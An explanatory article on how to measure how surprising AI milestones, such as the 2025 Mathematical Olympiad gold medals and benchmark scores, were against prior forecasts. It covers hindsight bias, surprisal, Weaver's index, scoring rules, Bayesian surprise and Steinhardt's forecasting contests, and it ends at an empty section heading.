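# Measuring surprise: how unexpected AI developments were against prior forecasts

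## What it takes to measure surprise

Measuring surprise means comparing the expectations people recorded beforehand with what happened, and quantifying the difference. The methods come from forecasting research, statistics and psychology, and they work for elections and energy prices as well as for artificial intelligence. Researchers apply them to AI because informed people disagree widely about how fast it will improve, and because many of its milestones have a clear test.

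One such milestone is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which pre-university students attempt six hard problems over two days and about 8% of them win gold. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI system had reached the gold standard. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in the fields concerned and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a later review by the organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance and the domain experts gave it 8.6%.

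Measuring surprise requires three things: an expectation recorded before anyone knew the outcome, a judgment of the outcome by criteria fixed in advance, and a scoring rule. A scoring rule is a formula that compares the forecast with the outcome and produces a numerical grade.

A prior expectation about a yes-or-no event is a probability. For a date or a quantity, forecasters usually give a median, the value they think is as likely to prove too low as too high, and a range around it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, 296 people have contributed to *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), and in one snapshot their combined estimate was 15 August 2026. Without the range, a date like that is little help in measuring surprise. Suppose two forecasters both give 2028 as their median for some event, but one puts the middle half of her probability between 2027 and 2029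 and the other puts it between 2024 and 2036. If the event happens in 2025, the first forecaster should be much more surprised than the second. In prediction markets, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as the crowd's probability.

Forecasters call the ruling on a question's outcome its resolution, and small differences in wording can decide it. Only an open-source AI counts for the Metaculus question, so the closed systems of Google and OpenAI could not settle it. A bet between two researchers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, needed far more detailed terms. In November 2021 they gave their probabilities that an AI would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. A reader then opened a play-money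 market on the site Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, where Christiano later specified his terms. The AI had to solve enough problems within the contestants' 4.5 hours a day, with no credit for partial solutions. Its developers had to choose the software and its settings before the contest, so that no company could make a hundred attempts and report the best one.

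Even then, the two forecasts had different deadlines. Yudkowsky had asked whether the capability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano had considered only an AI built before the 2025 contest. Christiano wrote that he would have said 10% instead of 8% if developers could keep attempting the 2025 problems until December.

The outcome was clear enough for him to concede. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google's system solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42, and that the contest's own coordinators graded its answers. The coordinators vouched only for the answers and did not examine the system or how Google had run it. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, describes a test with the same time limits and no access to tools or the internet.

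Much of the other evidence on AI uses benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which developers score their systems. Forecasts about benchmarks are simpler to resolve because the outcome is a score. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes one early use. Forecasters whom Steinhardt had commissioned in 2021 predicted scores on several benchmarks, and progress on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, was much faster than they expected.

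Common scoring rules give forecasters a worse score the less probability they put on what happened. One bad score does not show that a forecaster reasoned badly. Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give 2.3% happen about 23 times in a thousand, and the Olympiad result could have been one of the 23. Judging calibration takes many questions: something like a hundred resolved ones just to tell a forecaster whose "70%" events happen 70% of the time from one whose "70%" events happen 60% of the time, and more for a confident verdict. The choice of questions also matters, because an analyst who scores only the outcomes that made headlines will find large surprises however good the forecasters were.

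### Surprising to whom, and as of when

How surprising the gold medal was depends on whose expectations are considered and at what date, and these varied widely. *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, published by the research group Epoch AI shortly before the 2025 contest, gave a 70% chance of gold to AlphaProof, a specialised Google DeepMind system that had helped to reach the silver standard in 2024. The estimate assumed that Google would release a result. Traders on Manifold were at 45% at one point in 2025 before the contest.

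| Observer | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | The technical capability for gold exists by the end of 2025 | 16% or more |
| Christiano | November 2021 | An AI built before the contest wins gold, 2022–2025 | 8% |
| Superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI wins gold as early as it did | 2.3% |
| Domain experts | June–October 2022 | AI wins gold as early as it did | 8.6% |
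| Manifold traders | 2025, before the contest | AI wins gold by the end of 2025 | 45% |
| Epoch AI | Shortly before the contest | AlphaProof wins gold, if Google releases a result | 70% |

The rows describe slightly different events, so the forecasts differ only partly because of opinion. Still, some people saw the medal coming, and by the summer of 2025 an informed observer could think it more likely than not. Measuring surprise therefore requires knowing when each forecast was made and how much thought went into it, as well as who made it. In 2021, Christiano first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, then moved up to 8% within the same week because he had looked at old problems and medal thresholds, not because AI had changed.

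A group's median forecast may match the belief of hardly anyone in the group, so a result near the median can still surprise members at both ends. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later.

### Why remembered surprise is not a measurement

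People who know an outcome tend to judge it more likely than they would have beforehand. This hindsight bias makes it unreliable to ask people after an event how surprised they were. The classic demonstration is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in a medical journal in 2003). Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. One group was not told the outcome. Four other groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different ending as the true one. Three of these groups therefore read a false ending. Everyone then estimated the probability of all four endings based on the passage.

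In all 24 comparisons, students who were told that an ending had happened gave it a higher average probability than students who were not. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. In one run of the Gurkha case, uninformed students gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while students told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Measured in odds, the increase was larger for less likely endings, so the distortion is worst for the events that should count as large surprises.

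Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of the uninformed students, a gap not significantly smaller than before. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. Knowing the outcome therefore distorts people's judgment of both what they would have thought and what others could have known.

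A companion study tested actual memories. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had people estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. Many events they had first called extremely unlikely did occur, but they remembered almost none of them as surprises.

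FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three later attempts to repeat the 1975 work, one successful and two not. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found a substantial average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered version with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12 in the expected direction. The other failed attempt, by Pinto in 2024, may not be independent of theirs, because it adds the same questions about depressive symptoms and reports its main result in almost the same sentence.

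The size of the bias in this particular task is therefore unsettled, but the wider evidence for it does not depend on the vignettes. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own retrospective, reports that researchers have found the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. The bias may even accompany real learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 finding by Groß and colleagues that people misremembered their old estimates as closer to the truth even when they had learned only facts about other items in the same domain. Their estimates for new items also improved. Someone who has followed AI closely since 2022 may well have better views now but remember their earlier ones less accurately.

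Testimony can also overstate surprise. Willison (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher on the gold medal: "It was a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI." That may be true, but the remark comes with no earlier probabilities to check it against, and people announcing a result have a reason to stress how unexpected it was.

### Improbable, informative, important

Calling a development surprising can mean that it was improbable, that it changed what people believe, or that it matters. These are separate questions, and their answers differ for the Olympiad.

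Besides the 70% for AlphaProof, the Epoch AI forecaster gave only a 5% chance before the contest that a large language model (the kind of general-purpose system behind chatbots) would either produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, which are usually the hardest. Models from Google and OpenAI both solved problem 3, so an event he had given a 5% chance happened. Yet within weeks he wrote *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). His forecast had used the problem's number as a proxy for its difficulty, but problem 3 was unusually easy for its position that year. The coach of the US team rated it 25 on a difficulty scale where the one unsolved problem rated 50, and Google had announced in May that its model could solve a problem rated 30.

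In 2022 Christiano had anticipated a much larger change of mind. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt rather than gradual rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. He expected to update somewhat less if AI still couldn't solve the hardest problems. The two reactions are compatible because they are measured from different dates. Christiano's starting point was 2022, so his update would reflect more than three years of progress, most of which Epoch AI's author had already taken into account from earlier results by July 2025.

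Neither set of numbers measures whether the medal mattered. Epoch AI saw its main value in the reliability it showed. The models had a single submission for each problem and produced five complete proofs without a logical gap, in ordinary mathematical prose that software could not check automatically. If that skill carries over to other work whose quality is hard to verify, the result could be important even to someone who had fully expected it. Conversely, an outcome can be very improbable and still teach an onlooker nothing, as with any particular draw of lottery numbers.

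Recorded expectations about AI come from forecasting tournaments, expert surveys, prediction markets, asset prices, extrapolated trends, and predictions that researchers collected before running an experiment. These sources capture different people's beliefs, at different dates and in different forms, and each form needs a suitable formula for measuring surprise.

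## The formulas for surprise

The simplest measure needs only one number from the forecaster, the probability of what then happened. Surprisal is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability:

surprisal = −log₂ p

Surprisal is measured in bits. An event with probability one half has a surprisal of one bit, an event with probability one quarter has two, and each further halving of the probability adds one bit. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which corresponds to 5.4 bits, slightly more than a coin landing heads five times in a row. The domain experts' 8.6% corresponds to 3.5 bits, and the 45% on Manifold before the contest corresponds to 1.2.

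Because surprise is measured on a logarithmic scale, the surprises of independent events can be added. Two independent events with probabilities of 10% and 5% have surprises of 3.3 and 4.3 bits, for a total of 7.6. However, forecasts about AI are seldom independent, because one year of fast progress can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks at once. If a forecaster who had learned of one event would have given a second a 50% chance, the second adds only one bit, whatever probability she gave it a year earlier.

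If a forecaster gives an event zero probability and it happens, the surprisal is infinite, which is why *Modeling as surprise* (2022) advises against ever assigning a zero. People who answer surveys do write 0%, so an analyst has to replace the zeros with a small number. A floor of 1% turns such an answer into 6.6 bits and a floor of 0.1% turns it into 10, so the analyst's choice can largely determine a group's average. The result also depends on whether the analyst averages the forecasts or the surprisals. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 19%, the surprisal of their average forecast is 3.3 bits, but the average of their surprisals is 4.5. Anyone who publishes a figure for "the experts" should state which method they used.

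### Rare events that surprise nobody

Improbable events often happen without surprising anyone. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, 2016) gives the example of parking at a shopping mall next to a green BMW with a 5 in its number plate. Parking next to that exact car was very unlikely, so its surprisal is high, but the driver isn't surprised because they had no expectation about which car would be there. Two other measures correct for this by comparing the outcome's probability with the probabilities of the other possible outcomes.

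Suppose a forecaster divides the possible values of next year's best score on a benchmark into four bands. She gives a probability of 0.50 to scores under 40%, 0.30 to scores from 40% to 60%, 0.15 to scores from 60% to 80%, and 0.05 to anything higher. The best score turns out to be 85%. The surprisal is −log₂ 0.05, or 4.32 bits.

She should have expected some surprisal whatever happened. The expected amount is the entropy of her forecast, which is the average of the bands' surprisals weighted by their probabilities: 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.30 × 1.74 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 1.65 bits. The actual surprisal was 4.32 bits, so the excess over the expected amount was 2.67 bits. With a thousand equally likely outcomes, every outcome has a surprisal of about 10 bits, but the entropy is also about 10 bits, so the excess is zero.

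The mathematician Warren Weaver proposed a similar correction in 1948. As Cook, in *A surprising result about surprise index*, explains it, Weaver divided the sum of the squared probabilities by the probability of what occurred:

Weaver's index = (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) / p

The numerator is the average probability that the forecaster should expect to have given to the outcome. An index of 1 means that the outcome was about as probable as outcomes usually are under her forecast. If all outcomes are equally likely, the index is 1 however many there are. Cook contrasts this with the number of legs of a randomly chosen person, where almost all the probability is on two and any other number has a very high index. In the benchmark example, the squared probabilities add up to 0.365, and dividing by 0.05 gives 7.3.

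| Best score | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Surprisal minus entropy (bits) | Weaver's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40% | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.73 |
| 40–60% | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.09 | 1.22 |
| 60–80% | 0.15 | 2.74 | 1.09 | 2.43 |
| Over 80% | 0.05 | 4.32 | 2.67 | 7.30 |

The correction makes a large difference for forecasts of counts. Suppose someone expects about 100 incidents next year, with the usual random (Poisson) variation, and exactly 100 occur. No other count was more likely, but the probability of exactly 100 was only 4%, so the surprisal is 4.6 bits. That is more than for the benchmark score that beat nearly all expectations. Weaver's index is 0.7. Weaver could not work out the sum for such forecasts, but Cook reports that R. M. Redheffer solved the Poisson case in 1951.

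In another example from Faraji and colleagues, people are waiting to hear which of four candidates will be the next chief executive. One thinks the first candidate has a 75% chance and the second 25%. A colleague has no opinion and gives all four 25%. If the second candidate wins, the surprisal is two bits for both people, but most people would say that the one with a favourite should be more surprised. The excess over entropy matches this intuition, at 1.2 bits for the person with a favourite and zero for the colleague.

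With this correction, a forecaster can avoid surprise by having no opinion. Someone who spreads probability evenly over all possible outcomes always gets a Weaver index of 1 and an excess of zero, though the forecast is uninformative. A low value of either measure therefore doesn't show that a forecast was good.

### How the outcomes are divided

All these numbers depend on where the forecaster or the analyst puts the boundaries between outcomes. In the table below, the forecast and the actual score of 85% are the same in every row, and only the bands change.

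| Bands | Surprisal (bits) | Surprisal minus entropy (bits) | Weaver's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 4.32 | 2.67 | 7.3 |
| Top two merged (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 2.32 | 0.84 | 1.9 |
| Top band split into two of 0.025 | 5.32 | 3.62 | 14.6 |
| Bottom three merged (0.95, 0.05) | 4.32 | 4.04 | 18.1 |
| Bottom band split into ten of 0.05 | 4.32 | 1.01 | 2.8 |

Surprisal depends only on the band in which the outcome fell. Merging that band with its neighbour removes two bits, and halving it adds one. Redividing the other bands leaves surprisal unchanged but can change the other two measures substantially. Weaver's index, for example, rises from 7.3 to 18.1 if the question becomes "Will the score pass 80%?", or falls to 2.8 if the low scores are split into many narrow bands.

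Anyone who chooses the bands after seeing the result can therefore change the measured surprise considerably. News reports tend to reduce a development to two outcomes, what happened and everything else, and this division makes Weaver's index largest here. Keeping the bands the forecasters used guards against this. Comparisons between forecasters are also safer than absolute values. If one forecaster gave the top band 5% and another gave it 20%, their surprisals differ by two bits, and the difference stays the same when the band is subdivided, provided both would divide it in the same proportions.

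### Scoring rules

Forecasting researchers mostly want to grade forecasters, but their methods also produce a measure of surprise. They prefer proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster her best expected score when she states the probabilities she believes. One such rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the outcome. Apart from the sign and the choice of base, it is the same as surprisal.

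The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The Brier score is proper because it squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. Her expected score is 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30, which is worse, if she exaggerates and says 100%. If the score used the absolute difference instead of the square, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating.

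The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities when a rare event happens. For the Olympiad medal, the superforecasters score 0.95 and the domain experts 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. A forecaster who had given the medal a one in a hundred chance would score 0.98, and one who had given it one in a million would score almost exactly 1, although their surprisals are 6.6 and 19.9 bits. The logarithmic score separates these two sharply, though it also lets a single confident mistake outweigh years of good forecasts. That is a drawback for an organisation choosing forecasters, but less of one for a study of surprise, which is largely about such mistakes.

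Neither score takes account of near misses. Suppose a second forecaster also gave the top band 5%, but put 50% on the band just below it and only 15% on the lowest. Her surprisal is also 4.32 bits, and her Brier score, summed over all four bands, is the same as the original forecaster's. The ranked probability score distinguishes the two forecasts by adding up the squared errors in the probability placed below each boundary between bands. The original forecaster scores 1.79 and the second scores 1.13, where lower is better.

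The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this at every possible value instead of at a few boundaries, so it needs no bands:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is x or lower, y is the actual outcome, and the bracketed term switches from 0 to 1 when x reaches y. CRPS has the same units as the thing predicted, such as years or points. If the forecast is a single value with no range, CRPS is the size of the error. Averaging is a weakness where extremes matter, because two forecasts can get nearly the same average CRPS even if one gives far too little probability to extreme outcomes.

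### Percentiles and years early

The forecast percentile is the share of the forecast distribution that lies below the actual outcome. *Use Normal Predictions*, a post on tracking one's own predictions, gives an example. Early in the 2020 lockdown, its author predicted 15,000 COVID deaths in Denmark by 2022, with a standard deviation of 5,000. The actual number was 3,200, which is 2.4 standard deviations below the prediction, or about the 1st percentile of a bell curve.

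Unlike surprisal, a percentile shows the direction of the error. A high percentile means faster progress than the forecaster expected for benchmark scores, and slower progress for dates. The percentile also doesn't depend on the choice of units or bands. But once an outcome lies beyond almost all of the distribution, the percentile hardly changes, however far beyond it the outcome is. Many forecasters also supply only a median and two or three other points, so the percentile of an extreme outcome depends on the curve the analyst draws through them.

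Percentiles and scores can rank the same two forecasters differently. Suppose both expect an AI system to reach a rating of 1,500 on a chess-style scale, one with a standard deviation of 50 points and the other with 300, and the rating turns out to be 1,600.

| Measure | Standard deviation 50 | Standard deviation 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast percentile | 98th | 63rd |
| Surprisal minus entropy | 2.2 bits | −0.6 bits |
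| Logarithmic score, as surprisal per rating point | 9.9 bits | 9.6 bits |
| CRPS | 73 points | 83 points |

The narrow forecaster is clearly the more surprised of the two, by both percentile and excess surprisal. Their logarithmic scores are nearly the same, and the narrow forecaster has the better CRPS because the other forecast was so vague. CRPS values are therefore a poor guide to who was surprised.

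For dates, the easiest figure to quote is "years early", the gap between the date of an event and the median date in the forecast. It ignores the forecast's spread. The two imaginary forecasters both named 2028, one with a middle half of 2027–2029 and the other with 2024–2036. When the event came in 2025, it was three years early for both. But 2025 lies near the 2nd percentile of the narrow forecast, assuming a bell curve, and near the 30th of the wide one. A three-year error is also larger relative to a forecast made four years ahead than to one made forty years ahead.

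Selection is a more serious problem, because an analyst can calculate "years early" only for events that have happened. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten milestones a median date of 2030, and an analyst checks in December 2026. Every milestone in the data will be early, because the late ones have not happened yet. The average will show that AI is ahead of schedule, regardless of how good the forecasts are. The analyst can avoid this by scoring all ten milestones, including those that have not happened, on the forecast probability that each would happen by the end of 2026.

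### Ranges that are too narrow

Calibration researchers use the term "surprise index" for the share of outcomes that fall outside people's stated 98% ranges. This is not the same as Weaver's ratio. For well-calibrated people, the share is 2%. The measure goes back to experiments that Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa reported in 1969, mostly with Harvard business students who gave ranges for unknown quantities. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) reviews later research up to 1980.

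The ranges were far too narrow. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) sums up this literature and reports that typically 20–45% of true values fall outside 98% ranges. People also misjudge their middle ranges. Alpert and Raiffa, as quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), found twice as many true values outside the middle 50% as inside it, when the numbers should have been equal. Training with feedback helped somewhat, lowering the surprise index from 39% to 23% in two of their groups.

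Experts also underestimate their uncertainty. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe an analysis by Henrion and Fischhoff of successive measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light. New results should have fallen more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old ones about 2% of the time, but did so 10–40% of the time. Weather forecasters are the classic exception, probably because they make many similar forecasts and quickly learn the result of each, which forecasters of AI milestones cannot do.

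Forecasters' overconfidence affects how to read every other measure. For projections of population and energy use, Hammitt and Shlyakhter find that an outcome more than two stated standard deviations away, which should happen about 5% of the time, has a true chance of almost one half. Such an outcome has a surprisal of 4.3 bits using the forecaster's stated probability, but only about one bit after correcting for the record of such forecasts. The other three bits reflect the forecaster's overconfidence more than the event. Making the same correction for AI would require a long record of comparable forecasts by the same people.

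The surprise index also needs many questions. A well-calibrated person who gives ten independent 98% ranges has an 18% chance of missing at least once, so one miss is weak evidence of poor calibration. Three misses would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that is less than one in a thousand. The index counts misses but doesn't record their size, so it measures the forecaster's calibration rather than how surprising any particular event was.

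### Change of belief

The measures so far compare a forecast with an outcome. Bayesian surprise, which Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi developed, compares a person's beliefs before and after the outcome. She starts with probabilities for several hypotheses about the world and revises them by Bayes' theorem. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old, summed over the hypotheses:

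Bayesian surprise = Σ new × log₂ (new / old)

Suppose some event has a 10% chance if AI progress is fast and a 1% chance if it is slow. An observer who is 30% sure that progress is fast gives the event a probability of 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.037, so its surprisal is 4.8 bits. When the event happens, her probability of fast progress rises to 0.030 / 0.037, or 81%. Her Bayesian surprise is 0.81 × log₂ (0.81 / 0.30) + 0.19 × log₂ (0.19 / 0.70), or 0.81 bits.

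| Earlier belief in fast progress | Surprisal (bits) | Later belief in fast progress | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1 | 34% | 0.61 |
| 30% | 4.8 | 81% | 0.81 |
| 95% | 3.4 | 99.5% | 0.05 |

Neither surprisal nor the change in an observer's beliefs can substitute for the other. The observer who was already 95% sure gets 3.4 bits of surprisal but barely updates. The sceptic at 5% gets the most surprisal of the three, but she changes her beliefs less than the observer at 30% because she started out so confident in slow progress.

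*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* splits surprisal into Bayesian surprise and the uncertainty that remains after the update. For the observer at 30%, 0.81 of the 4.76 bits are belief change. Neither hypothesis explains the other 3.95 bits, since the event was improbable even if progress was fast. An event can therefore never change beliefs by more bits than its surprisal.

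Christiano's statements about the Olympiad provide a rough example. He put the probability of the medal at 8%, so the surprise of the medal is 3.6 bits. He anticipated that his probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, a Bayesian surprise of only 0.08 bits, and that his probability of a hard takeoff would rise from 30% to 50%, a Bayesian surprise of 0.13 bits. These are substantial changes of mind by ordinary standards, so a Bayesian surprise of a tenth of a bit is not negligible.

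Definitions of surprise differ in the direction of the comparison. *A Computational Theory of Surprise* (Baldi, 2002) measures the divergence from the old beliefs to the new, which would give 0.89 bits instead of 0.81 for the observer at 30%, and 0.10 instead of 0.05 for the one at 95%. A later definition by Itti and Baldi, quoted in *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013), compares new with old, as here. That definition also includes a unit, the "wow", for a doubling of the probability of a single hypothesis. Baldi thought that the direction usually makes no difference, but it doubles the smaller figure here, so anyone publishing such numbers should state which direction they used.

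Baldi's motivating example was the "white snow" on an untuned television. Each frame of random dots is extremely improbable and so has a very high surprisal, yet the snow is boring to watch. When it first appears, a viewer revises her beliefs sharply, since it could mean a storm or a fault. After a few seconds she expects random dots, and further frames don't change her beliefs. Baldi also showed that in simple cases the Bayesian surprise of each new observation shrinks in inverse proportion to the number already seen. Someone who follows AI results every week will therefore be less surprised each time than someone who looks once a year, even if both end up with the same beliefs.

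Bayesian surprise is harder to compute from the historical record than the other measures. Forecasting tournaments usually record the probability of an event, but seldom the hypotheses behind it or how likely the event would be under each. Repeated forecasts help a little, as do price movements in a prediction market. The measure also can't account for a hypothesis that is missing from the list. In *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, Maguire, Moser and colleagues regard this situation as the essence of surprise. In their view, a surprising observation undermines the existing model and suggests that something else caused it. An event that is improbable under both fast and slow progress could be due to chance, or it could be a sign that "fast" and "slow" were the wrong hypotheses to consider.

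### Eighteen definitions

With so many formulas, it is natural to ask which one is correct. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compared ten measures from neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them have two versions, depending on whether the observer allows for sudden changes in the environment, and this makes 18 definitions in all. They sort them into four kinds by what each one measures:

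- how badly a prediction missed, as with surprisal and squared error;
- how strongly an observation suggests that the environment has changed;
- how badly it clashes with a belief, allowing for the observer's confidence;
- how much the observer learned, as with Bayesian surprise.

Modirshanechi and colleagues call two measures of surprise indistinguishable if one always rises when the other does, because no experiment could then tell which of them a person's reactions follow. Surprisal and 1 − p are indistinguishable because they rank any set of events in the same order. Surprisal and Bayesian surprise are distinguishable, as the example of the sceptic in the table above shows.

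Measures of change can even move in the opposite direction from surprisal. The Bayes factor surprise divides the probability of an observation under a fresh start, with everything learned so far forgotten, by its probability under the observer's current beliefs. For the benchmark forecaster, a fresh start might mean 25% for each band, and the score of 85% then has a ratio of 0.25 / 0.05, or 5. If she allows for sudden changes, a higher fresh-start probability lowers the event's surprisal, because she was partly prepared for it, but raises its Bayes factor surprise, because the event is stronger evidence of a change. This kind of comparison is useful for judging whether AI has departed from its old trend, but not for grading last year's forecasts.

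None of these formulas is a good model of the feeling of surprise. In *Human Perception of Surprise*, Chhibber, Goh and colleagues (2018) asked 106 people online to judge how surprising they found facts such as which categories a film star or a dwarf planet belongs to. One algorithm scored each fact by how little the subject resembled other members of its category. Its scores correlated only weakly with people's judgments (0.27), and people were much less likely to be surprised by facts they said they knew. The algorithm used resemblance between Wikipedia articles rather than recorded probabilities, so the result is only indirect evidence about surprisal. Still, it gives no reason to expect surprisal in bits to match how surprised people feel.

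Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, criticize both main families of measures. They argue that surprisal confuses rarity with learning. For example, a dart is very unlikely to land at any particular point on a board, but seeing where it lands teaches us little. They also argue that Bayesian surprise becomes less sensitive to new observations as evidence accumulates. Their example is the J particle, which lived far longer than other particles of its class. Physicists with many earlier measurements would barely have changed their beliefs about particle lifetimes after one odd observation, so Bayesian surprise would have been low even though the discovery was major.

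Wang and colleagues also object that both families score one observation at a time and flag it only when the score is high. They propose tracking how new observations change the estimated mutual information between a system's inputs and outputs, which is how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output. The estimate can rise or fall, so it can register confusion as well as learning. In simulations, including one of mapping pollution, a system that used this measure adapted better than systems that used the older ones. The method needs a stream of paired input and output measurements, which an automated laboratory has but a forecaster of AI milestones usually doesn't.

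Single observations are as hard to interpret in AI as elsewhere, but combining them is harder because AI results can share a cause. Suppose ten benchmark results all land above the 85th percentile of a forecaster's distributions. Each one alone is a mild surprise of at least 2.7 bits. If the ten were independent and the forecaster well calibrated, the chance of this happening would be about six in a billion. If a single cause, such as an unexpectedly good training method, raised all ten scores together, the chance could be close to 15%. The sum of the separate surprisals is the same in both cases, so an analyst also needs to know how strongly the forecaster expected the results to move together.

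## Forecasting tournaments scored after the fact

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities in answer to a fixed set of questions, and the organisers score them after the deadlines pass. Prize money or a public ranking gives participants a reason to think hard and state what they believe. The best-known example ran from 2011 to 2015 with funding from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the tournament showed that tracking accuracy can identify people and methods that do much better than simple baselines.

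For measuring surprise, a tournament's fixed list of questions matters more than its prizes. The organisers choose the questions before anyone knows which developments will make the news, and they score forecasts of dull outcomes as well as striking ones. But if nobody thought to ask about a development, there are no forecasts of it to score.

### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a forecasting contest covering four benchmarks. Participants on the forecasting platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a video, and the CIFAR-10 question concerned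 images subtly altered to fool the system.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The scores on MATH and MMLU were both above the forecasters' 90% ranges. The video score was slightly higher than forecast, and the score on altered images was slightly lower. On MATH, the forecasters had not expected a score of 52% until 2025, so the result came about three years early. Steinhardt, whose group had created MATH, had thought even the 2025 forecast was aggressive, because the best score in August 2021 was 6.9%.

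The size of the MATH surprise depended on when Google published one result. Its language model Minerva scored 50.3%, and Google released the results on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline, apparently by coincidence. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of far too low. The surprise would then have appeared at the next deadline, for which the forecasters expected only 21%.

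On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for the best scores on MATH and MMLU at the end of June 2023. MATH reached 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his distribution, and MMLU reached 86.4%, the 66th percentile. The crowd forecast on Metaculus was similar to his and slightly more accurate. The Hypermind forecasters had four more weeks and could read Steinhardt's published reasoning. They did well on MATH, but the MMLU score was again far outside their range. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, which Steinhardt said at the time was too low.

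*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarizes the experiment as showing that experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress, though it adds that Steinhardt and Metaculus were the best calibrated. This summary fits 2022 much better than 2023, when the same two scores greatly surprised one group of forecasters but barely surprised another.

A result near the middle of a forecast can still come about in unexpected ways. Steinhardt had listed improvements that might raise the MATH score and could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was about 19. He later estimated that about 8 points came from training the model on step-by-step solutions, while he had been thinking more about better ways to prompt a trained model. He had also forgotten that newer models would learn from more data. He also noted that two outcomes are a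 very small sample.

One participant in the Hypermind contest skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. Benchmark forecasts therefore measure surprise among people outside the laboratories, or insiders who have not yet seen the results.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

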